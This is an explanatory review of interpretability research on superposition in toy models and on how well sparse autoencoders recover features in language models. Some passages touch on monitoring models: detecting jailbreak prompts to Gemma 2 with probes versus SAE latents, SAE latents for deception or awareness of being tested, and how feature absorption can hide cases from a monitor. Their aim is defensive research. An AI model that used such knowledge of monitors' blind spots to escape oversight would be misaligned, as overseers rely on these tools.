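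## Which assumptions of the toy model of superposition fail in real networks?

Much of the theory of superposition comes from a network small enough to solve by hand. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained it on synthetic features and found that it stored more features than it had dimensions, often arranged in shapes such as pentagons. Two claims about real networks draw on this result and need separate evidence: that superposition occurs in them, and that their features are arranged as in the toy model. Elhage and colleagues thought superposition was likely to generalize but called the geometry "much more uncertain".

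### How a network stores extra features

The input x is a list of n features. Each one is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU(z) is another way to write max(0, z), and b is a list of constants called biases. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimizes the average of

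L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The output for one feature is

yᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ)

with the sum running over all the other features. This sum is the interference, and it is zero if every direction is at right angles to the rest. Only m directions can be.

Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the m most important features and drops the others, because interference of either sign would increase the loss more than representing an extra feature would reduce it. With the ReLU, negative totals become zero, so negative interference on an absent feature adds no loss. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference.

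Suppose a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each active with probability p. If it keeps only the first and outputs zero for the second, the average loss is p/3. It could instead give them opposite directions, with W = (1, −1), so that the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Errors then occur only when both features are active, and the average loss is p²/3. With p = 0.05, the loss from sharing the dimension is one-twentieth of the loss from dropping a feature. If both features are always active, the network does better to keep one and output the other's average value.

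The training results matched this reasoning. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept only the two most important features. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, a network stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

### The pentagon

The five feature directions form a pentagon, with neighbors 72 degrees apart, and each has squared length s. The dot product of two neighbors is s × cos 72° = 0.309s, and for two features 144 degrees apart it is −0.809s. A bias of −0.309s exactly cancels the interference from one active neighbor. An active feature of strength 1 then gives an output of s − 0.309s, which equals 1 if s = 1.447, so the bias is −0.447.

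| Active features, at strength 1 | Output for features 1 to 5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (72° apart) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4 |
| 1 and 3 (144° apart) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 | 2.2 |

The model reconstructs a single active feature exactly at full strength, but at half strength the output is 0.28. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both disappear from the output, and feature 2 appears even though it wasn't in the input.

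Independence keeps this failure rare. If each feature is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, features 1 and 3 are both active in one input out of 400. If they always occur together, they are both active in one input out of 20, even though each is as rare as before. Making them neighbors would then cut the squared error from 2.2 to 0.4. The order of features around the pentagon therefore matters when some tend to occur together, though it doesn't when they are independent and equally important.

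Interference also makes a network easier to attack, because small changes to several unimportant features can add up to a large change in an important one. Elhage and colleagues limited attacks to changes a tenth the size of an average input, measured by L2 distance, and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Obfuscated gradients hampered ordinary attacks on the sparsest networks, so the researchers calculated the best attacks directly. They hesitated to attribute adversarial examples in real networks to superposition.

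The pentagon depends on five assumptions:

- Features occur independently of one another.
- Each feature has a single direction, along which only its strength varies.
- The layer stores features but doesn't compute anything with them.
- Interference is passive noise, which the network filters once, at the output.
- The list of features is finite, and the researcher knows it.

### Features that occur together

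Real features are rarely independent. A text about Christmas is more likely than most to mention December, and any text about a poodle is also about a dog. To study this, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on features that always occurred together. The networks usually put such features at right angles to each other. If there wasn't room for that, they put them side by side, and with even less room, they merged them into one. They tended to give opposite directions to features that never occurred together.

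*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of network on data with more realistic correlations. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text, so the researchers still knew every feature, but the words occurred together as they do in real writing. Interference often helped here. For example, when "December" was active, it contributed to the output for "Christmas", which was likely to be active too.

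In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with words such as "summer" near the months in which people use them. In a network with 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by topic, such as sports. These clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but came back when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a standard training method that penalizes large weights. Earlier researchers had found both circles and clusters in real language models. The standard toy model, which produces shapes such as pentagons, doesn't explain either.

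Weight decay favors relying on the correlations between features, because this can take smaller weights than storing the features separately. To store d features separately and filter out the interference, a network needs directions of length about 1, so their squared lengths add up to about d. If it relies on the correlations instead, the total can be as low as m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is about a tenth as much.

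Relying on correlations doesn't remove the need for filtering. In a smaller test, Prieto and colleagues used twelve synthetic features whose correlations followed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the trained network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as Elhage and colleagues had found. The same data can therefore produce either geometry, depending on the number of dimensions. This work also doesn't show which geometry a language model has, because a network that reconstructs lists of words is still a toy model.

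Helpful interference also has a drawback. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the example of "Christmas in July", an unusual combination that a model may need to recover without help from familiar patterns.

### Are the days of the week one feature or seven?

A single direction seems a poor fit for the day of the week, because the days form a cycle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. In both models the activations formed circles, and the paper presents evidence that the models use these circles to work out their answers. GPT-2 also had circles but could not do the tasks, so finding a circle doesn't prove that a model uses it.

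These circles became the best-known evidence against one-dimensional features. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the points between the days are meaningful. They fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B, and moved an activation around it in equal steps at an early layer. If the ring were continuous, the response in later layers should have changed at a steady rate. Instead, it changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if the model had only seven states. The response was smoother when they moved an activation at a late layer.

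If the ring represented time continuously, "late on Monday" should lie partway towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." Almost all (99.8%) of the variation due to the hour lay outside the plane of the ring. The time of day moved an activation at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Steering the model along the ring barely changed the hour it predicted in sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", whereas steering it in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one or two hours. Activations from ordinary web text fell into seven clusters and did not fill the gaps between days.

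When a sentence left the day uncertain, the activation mostly moved along the "spoke" for one day instead of towards another day. This roughly matches the toy model's assumption of seven directions, each with a variable strength. The toy model still doesn't explain the calendar order, but correlations like those in the Wikipedia text could explain it.

The best-known counterexample to the assumption that features are one-dimensional is therefore weaker than it first appeared. The assumption may still fail for other features. Gupta and colleagues tested only the days of the week, and they cite work on features that are continuous by nature, such as a model's degree of belief.

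### Storing features and computing with them

The basic toy model only has to reproduce its input, whereas a layer of a real network has to compute something from its input. Elhage and colleagues began to address this by training a network to output the absolute value of every feature. A network can do this exactly with two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. When features were sparse enough, a network with 40 neurons and 100 features learned to approximate the absolute values of more than 40 features.

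Computing with features takes many more neurons than storing them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, if few enough features are active at once, the number a layer can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons, and the next layer can still read them easily. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied how many neurons a network needs to compute many results at once, such as whether both features in each of many pairs are active. They proved two rates of growth for F features:

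- storing the features can take as few as about log F neurons
- computing them takes at least about √(F log F) neurons

For a million features, the two expressions come to about 14 and 3,700. Both leave out constant factors, so only the size of the gap is meaningful. Adler and Shavit also proved that computing F features takes at least about F log F parameters, which makes the parameter count a good guide to how many features a network can compute. Estimates of that number based on storage alone could be far too high.

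Even reading stored features is harder than in the pentagon example, because several are usually active at once. Vompa considers a reader that takes one dot product per feature and then applies a threshold. If k of F features are active and the feature directions are random, about k log F dimensions are enough to make any particular combination readable with high probability. Guaranteeing this for every possible combination takes about k² log F dimensions, which is about 20 times as many when 20 features are active. Vompa also points out that transformers can in principle read features with a more powerful, step-by-step method. If they do, they could pack features too tightly for a single-step reader to detect.

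### Does the network correct its own errors?

In the toy model, the ReLU filters interference once and the calculation ends. A language model has dozens of layers, so small errors could build up across them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) therefore includes an error-correction circuit in its theoretical design. Such a circuit has to remove noise while preserving the features, so a network that contains one should respond more strongly to a push along a feature's direction than to an equal push in most other directions.

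In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) looked for this pattern in six language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They had no list of true features, so they built candidates from pairs of similar sentences. For example, the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home" gave a direction for gender. They took the activations for a short text at an early layer, pushed them in a chosen direction, and measured how far the activations near the end of the network moved. Small pushes had little effect. They recorded how large a push had to be to cause a substantial change, first along each of two directions and then along mixtures of them.

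They summarized the results with an exponent p in the formula

u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ = 1

Here u₁ is the push along the first direction, as a fraction of the push that would be enough on its own, and u₂ is the same for the second direction. If p = 2, only the overall size of the push matters after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity. The network can then have at most as many special directions as it has dimensions, which is too few for superposition. If p is above 2, pushing along a single special direction is more effective than pushing along a mixture of them.

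The exponent was about 2.3 for the directions built from sentence pairs. It was lower, but still above 2, for directions from a sparse autoencoder and from a method that searches for sensitive directions. It was about 2 for random directions and for the main axes of variation in the activations. As a check, the researchers tested a toy network with known features. The exponent was above 2 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the tested directions away from them.

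This is evidence that interference in language models isn't purely passive, but the effect is small. For two equally sensitive directions, p = 2.3 means an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a pure direction does. The experiment also can't prove that the models use the candidate directions as features. If the models do correct errors between layers, they may tolerate more overlap than a network that filters only once, in which case the toy model would underestimate how closely features can be packed.

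### A list that nobody has

The toy model's features are the entries of x. Researchers have no such list for a real network and haven't agreed on what would belong on it. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and preferred to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

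Whether a network appears to represent features as directions can depend on which features researchers test for. After their paper came out, Elhage and colleagues published a comment by the researcher Neel Nanda about a language model trained on random legal moves in the board game Othello. Nanda found that the model did represent the board with directions, because a simple linear test could recover from its activations whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Researchers had previously tested for whether each square was black or white. A more complex test could recover this but a linear one could not, which had looked like strong evidence that the model did not represent the board with directions.

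Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, also treat the definition of a feature as a basic unsolved problem. They suggest splitting up a network's weights instead of its activations, but they too tested their method only on toy networks, whose mechanisms they already knew. The method finds small pieces that have to be grouped into larger mechanisms. Knowing the mechanisms made the grouping easy, and they write that a network with unknown mechanisms will need a separate grouping algorithm.

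### The prediction that matched language models

One prediction based on the toy model has agreed well with results from language models of different sizes. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) studied how the loss of a slightly modified toy model falls as its width m grows. They made some features more frequent than others, as some words are in real text, and adjusted the weight decay to control how many features the network stored.

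With little superposition, the network stores only the most frequent features, and its loss depends on how common the missing ones are. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the network's width. With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only about 13%. With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from their overlaps. This loss falls roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, so doubling the width roughly halves it.

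The 1/m rule comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. If an m-dimensional space contains many more than m unit vectors, some pair must have a squared dot product of at least about 1/m, and well-spread vectors come close to this limit. The loss is a squared error, so it shrinks at the same rate.

Liu, Liu and Gore found strong superposition in four families of open language models, and the models' losses fell with width about as the toy model predicts. Their results also agreed with the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula for how a language model's loss depends on its size.

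The scaling result is better evidence that features overlap in language models than the existence of neurons with several meanings, which Elhage and colleagues had cited in support of their model. The one-layer experiments by Bricken and colleagues showed that such neurons can form even when features can't overlap across neurons. But the scaling result is still indirect evidence, because other theories also predict that loss falls as a power of model size. Vocabulary size isn't conclusive either, because a language model with directions for more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions could build them from a smaller set of shared features, such as "animal" and "plural".

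The match is even weaker evidence for the pentagon. The 1/m rule requires only that directions be spread out about as well as random ones. It doesn't depend on which features are neighbors, so we can't use it to determine whether they form polygons, circles or some other pattern.

The effect of weight decay in a toy model can depend on whether the features are correlated. In the model of Liu, Liu and Gore, where features are independent, strong weight decay reduces superposition by making the network drop rare features. In the model of Prieto and colleagues, where the features are correlated words, weight decay makes related features share directions. The two models therefore lead to different predictions about how weight decay affects a language model.

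### Two phases of superposition

The toy model itself behaves differently when it is larger. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained it on 10,000 equally important features, with about 50 active in each input, and varied the width. In narrow networks, some features had directions of normal length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though all the features were equally common. As the width grew, more features had directions of normal length, until at a critical width all of them did.

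The critical width grows in proportion to

E × log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features and n is the total. For E = 50 and n = 10,000, the expression equals 265, and the true width differs from it by a constant factor. Below the critical width, the loss depends only weakly on the width and grows in proportion to E. Above it, the loss falls as 1/m and grows roughly with the square of E. When some features are more common than others, the critical width is larger but the loss is lower.

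The 1/m rule therefore holds only for networks that are wide enough. The match that Liu, Liu and Gore found suggests that current language models are wide enough, but checking this directly requires knowing how many features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues listed the sparsity of real features among their open questions.

Guo and colleagues also place the polygons at small scale, where only a few features are active in a few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found such shapes with 400 features in 30 dimensions. But at the scale of 10,000 features, Guo and colleagues could predict the loss well by treating interference as random noise, without assuming any particular shape. The pentagon might therefore not appear in larger models, even if every assumption about the features were correct.

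### Comparing two models in superposition

If superposition is common, it also affects tests of whether a finding transfers. A standard test is to show two networks the same inputs and measure how similar their activations are. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) proved that three popular measures of this similarity depend on both which features each network has and how it packs them.

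Suppose two networks represent the same n features in m neurons each, using unrelated random directions. The similarity measures RSA and linear CKA then give a score of about m/(m + n), where identical arrangements score 1. With 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, the score is about 0.09. In simulations, two networks that shared only some features could score higher than two networks with identical features, if the second pair compressed its features more.

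A successful transfer can look like a failure if the small model has to pack the same features into fewer neurons than the large one, because the two will then look less alike than they are. Liu, Issa and colleagues note that smaller models tend to score lower. A partial remedy is to estimate the features first, for instance with sparse autoencoders, and compare those. In tests on existing vision and language models, this gave higher similarity scores than comparing the raw activations.

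The calculation assumes that features are uncorrelated, which is false for real text. It also assumes that the two networks' feature directions are independent, but networks with similar designs and training data may arrange their features in similar ways. The distortion between two real language models could therefore be much smaller than the calculated value.

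## Did sparse autoencoders that worked on toy data find the features of large models?

Sparse autoencoders recovered known features from synthetic data in 2022, and by 2024 they had found understandable directions in a commercial language model. Researchers still don't know whether those directions are the model's own features. They have no list of true features to check against, so they use other tests, and several of these give good scores to dictionaries that are partly random.

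### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes the activations x from one layer of a language model and computes a strength for each entry in the dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Researchers often call these entries latents, which distinguishes them from the model's true features. The second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by multiplying each latent's direction dᵢ by its strength and adding everything up, along with a constant c:

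x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

The number of latents, F, is usually many times larger than the number of activations. Training adjusts e, b, d and c to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes the SAE to use only a few latents for each input. λ sets the balance between the two. Multiplying each strength by the length of its direction prevents the SAE from reducing the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

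Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest latents for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct the activations using only the first part of its dictionary, which encourages it to put general concepts there.

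All these designs reward accurate reconstruction from a few latents, in the hope that this will also find the model's features, which none of them rewards directly.

### From synthetic data to Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested whether SAEs could recover known features from artificial activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They chose random directions as the true features, made a few of them active at a time, and trained SAEs on the sums. For each true feature, they found the latent whose direction had the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged these similarities. With enough latents and a suitable sparsity penalty λ, the SAE recovered the true features almost perfectly, but it did worse when λ was too high or too low. Computing this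 score requires knowing the true features, so nobody can use it to choose λ for a real model, where they are unknown.

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues took the next step by applying sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer, and found the latents much easier to explain than neurons. They also ran a baseline with random weights, and according to Heap and colleagues, automated explanation scores clearly separated it from the trained model.

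Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that they weren't active on any of 10 million tokens. The largest SAE therefore had about 12 million working latents.

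One of the working latents responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm, errors in code and deception. Templeton and colleagues checked their clearest examples in two ways. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate from 0 to 3 how well a latent's description matched the text that activated it. They also changed the latent's strength, a technique called steering, and observed whether the studied model's output changed accordingly.

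The method therefore transferred in that it still produced usable latents in a much larger model, but researchers judged its success differently. With synthetic data they could measure the share of true features recovered, while for Claude 3 Sonnet they checked whether latents made sense and influenced the output. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their set of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to test whether it captured the model's computations.

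### A harder synthetic test

The early synthetic tests may also have been too easy. They typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many latents as dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore put 3,200 random features into 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at once. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and set its sparsity to the correct value, which nobody could do for a real model.

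When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 features, where a feature counts as found if some latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

The TopK result shows that the task was possible, so the other three designs had learned wrong directions that still reconstructed the data fairly well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the best match for any given activation typically has a cosine of about a third, which accounts for about a tenth of the activation's squared length. An SAE that can combine 20 such directions can therefore reconstruct the activation fairly well without finding the true ones.

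Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. The most common were active in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

Differences in feature frequency explain much of the gap between 71% and 7–9%. In data like this, the most common 8% of features account for more than half of all activity. An SAE that learns those features and approximates the rest will reconstruct the data fairly well, even though most of its dictionary is wrong. The features it misses could matter a great deal to someone looking for rare behavior such as deception.

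### Features that hide inside other features

The features in that test were independent, but real concepts come in hierarchies, and the sparsity penalty can then favor a wrong dictionary. Suppose a model has one direction for "dog" and another, at right angles to it, for "poodle". In a text about a poodle, both features are active at strength 1. An SAE whose latents match these two features incurs a penalty of 2. It could instead give the poodle latent a direction halfway between the two features and use it alone, at strength √2. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is only about 1.41, but the "dog" latent now responds to every dog except poodles.

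Researchers call this feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in earlier work. It is a particular problem for monitoring, because someone who checked the latent's strongest examples would see only dogs and wouldn't notice the missing poodles. TopK doesn't avoid the problem, because absorption frees one of the k latents it allows to be active.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built *SynthSAEBench*, a larger synthetic test with hierarchies and correlations among its features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a language model probably also has fewer latents than the model has features. They matched each latent with its closest feature and scored its detection of that feature with F1, which falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. The best SAEs reached about 0.88, while linear probes,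 simple classifiers trained on labeled examples of each feature, reached 0.974.

Every feature in this benchmark is a single direction, and SAEs still made errors. Some people attribute the poor results of SAEs on language models to features that aren't single directions, but that can't be the full explanation. The benchmark also shows that better reconstruction can accompany worse features. The matching pursuit SAE, which picks its latents one after another and has a more flexible encoder, explained the most variance but did poorly at finding features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features more tightly, it got better at reconstruction but worse at finding them.

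It isn't settled which SAE design works best, even when the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka SAEs learned the best latents. Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on the same benchmark and found that, of four designs, Matryoshka recovered features worst and TopK best. Their score averages over all the true features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso averaged over the latents, so a dictionary with a few thousand good latents but many missing features can score well on the latent average and badly on the feature average. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also cautions that the percentage of features recovered depends on the rule for matching them.

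A latent may match a true feature's direction without detecting the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, took latents whose directions had a cosine of at least 0.90 with a true feature and checked whether they fired when that feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of them never did, and in a degraded one, as many as 77% never did. Some of the latents that never fired had almost exactly the right direction. The decoder had learned the feature but the encoder couldn't detect it, so a recovery score based only on directions would count these latents as successes.

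### Random models and random dictionaries

The randomized baseline that had worked on a one-layer model gave a much less reassuring result on larger models. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with the weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size. A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the tokens marked in a text had activated each latent.

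In the smallest model, latents from the random copies had relatively low scores. The gap narrowed as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion parameters the results for trained and random models overlapped, so a check that seemed sound on one layer failed to transfer. The scores were near chance only in a control where each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

The random models still passed on information about which token was in the input, so the SAEs had something to find. A latent that responds only to the word "bridge" is easy to describe, whether or not the model has learned anything about bridges. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In later layers, the trained model's latents responded to a wider range of tokens, as latents for abstract concepts should, while the random models' latents still responded to only one or a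 few. The SAEs may well have learned more from the trained models, but the usual explanation score couldn't detect it. Guided Backprop failed differently in the saliency tests, because the map itself hardly changed between trained and randomized models.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE and left the language model alone. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 on Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three restricted versions:

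- Frozen decoder: the latents' directions are random and never change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions start at random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- Frozen encoder: the weights that determine which inputs activate each latent are random, and the SAE learns only thresholds and directions.

If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned the right features, the fully trained SAE should win easily. In the explanation test, where guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.90 and the best restricted version 0.87. The table shows three other tests for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active:

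| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing test picks the latent that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies new ones. Guessing scores 0.5. The trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) beat that by 22 points, and an SAE with random directions beat it by 19. Korznikov and colleagues explain that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck.

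The editing test measures whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others. After a successful edit, the model might place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, since it changes no target and preserves everything. The frozen decoder's score of 0.55 is therefore close to no effect, and only the soft-frozen version matches the trained SAE.

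The soft-frozen version is also less random than its name suggests, because its latents can learn to line up partly with features. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting value, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any starting direction lying within the 0.8 limit of a particular feature is practically zero, so the latents can't line up fully with most features. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, although the largest possible cosine with a perpendicular feature fell to about 0.3.

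The results on Llama-3-8B were also close. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.75 in probing and the fully trained one 0.77, and in editing they scored 0.52 and 0.53. The editing scores are weak evidence about either SAE because both are near the score for making no edit. Across both models, the fully trained SAEs were better by a statistically significant margin in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. The fully trained SAEs had therefore learned something useful, but much less than their scores alone would suggest.

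TopK's success on synthetic data didn't carry over to Gemma either. Its restricted versions came about as close to matching the fully trained one as the other designs' restricted versions did. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's near-perfect recovery on synthetic data probably resulted from the simplified setup. They present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of the method. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design also train the three restricted versions and report the difference on each test.

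### Comparisons with simpler tools

Researchers can also test an SAE without a list of the model's features by giving it a practical task and checking whether it does better than existing tools. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this kind, on detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The team trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

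A linear probe was nearly perfect at detecting jailbreaks, even on new prompts. A detector that used a single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data well, and one with about 20 latents fitted it but did distinctly worse on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. The detector had been expected to cope better with new jailbreaks because it relied on a few meaningful latents, while a linear probe uses all the activations and might pick up irrelevant patterns.

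Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. It did significantly worse on new prompts, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. These results and similar findings elsewhere led the team to deprioritize basic SAE research.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs as classifiers in difficult conditions. They report in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that SAE probes did not consistently beat the baselines. SAEs had at first looked promising for finding misleading patterns and bad labels in datasets, but simple methods without an SAE did about as well.

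The main comparison for steering is *AxBench* (2025), in which Wu, Arora and colleagues tried to make models include given concepts in their answers. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer with grades of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any grade of 0 scores 0.

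Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs also did worse than a simple method that takes the average activation for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. This method also detected concepts better than SAEs did. It needs labeled examples, but Wu and colleagues used only 144 per concept. They took the concepts from the published labels of SAE latents, which should have favored the SAEs if the labels were right.

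Poor labels may have been why SAEs steered badly. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabeled latents in Gemma 2 by matching them with the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, but not as well as prompting.

This only partly answers Wu and colleagues, because it changes the task. Jørgensen and Hansen screened out latents that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept the 50 best matches between latents and tags for each site. They showed that an SAE contains some latents that are good for steering, but a user who starts with a particular concept needs a good latent for that concept.

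### Were these the right tests?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the DeepMind experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that generalize better than a linear probe. A probe learns from labeled examples of exactly the concept the researcher wants to detect, but the model may represent the world using different concepts. For example, it may have no single feature for "harmful intent" as a safety team defines it.

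Marks thinks interpretability is more useful when labels are unavailable. In earlier work, he and his colleagues studied a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. They used an SAE to find and remove the latents related to gender, without any data that separated gender from profession. But he acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

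Smith and colleagues at DeepMind also argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. The few clear successes they knew of mostly involved narrow problems, such as stopping a model from writing a certain kind of code. They still found SAEs useful for exploring data. In their own project, they learned from the latents that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, for example in whether they ended with brackets. They fixed this before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probes.

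In the discussion that followed, Marks agreed with a commenter who compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, whose groupings of data may be useful without being the only correct ones. On that view, an SAE can suggest explanations, but finding a latent for deception doesn't show that the model has exactly that concept. The failures on synthetic data matter a great deal to anyone who hoped to list all of a model's features and check that none is dangerous, but less to someone who uses SAEs only to suggest explanations.

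### How researchers use SAEs in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team still uses SAEs in safety work. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson called them a valuable tool for studying worrying behavior in *Circuits Updates*. The team usually starts with a conversation in which a model behaved badly and looks for important latents active in it, such as those for distress or awareness of being tested. It can then use those latents to monitor other conversations or to build an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influence one another and the output.

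The work is slow, because even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of latent activations, and many concern syntax or particular words. Der and colleagues therefore averaged the activations over a whole message before training the SAE. In one example, a chatbot answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. An ordinary SAE's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the SAE trained on averages was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge chose the averaged latents as the more complete description of a message 77% of the time. But they were less specific. The judge picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time using averaged latents, compared with 95% using ordinary ones.

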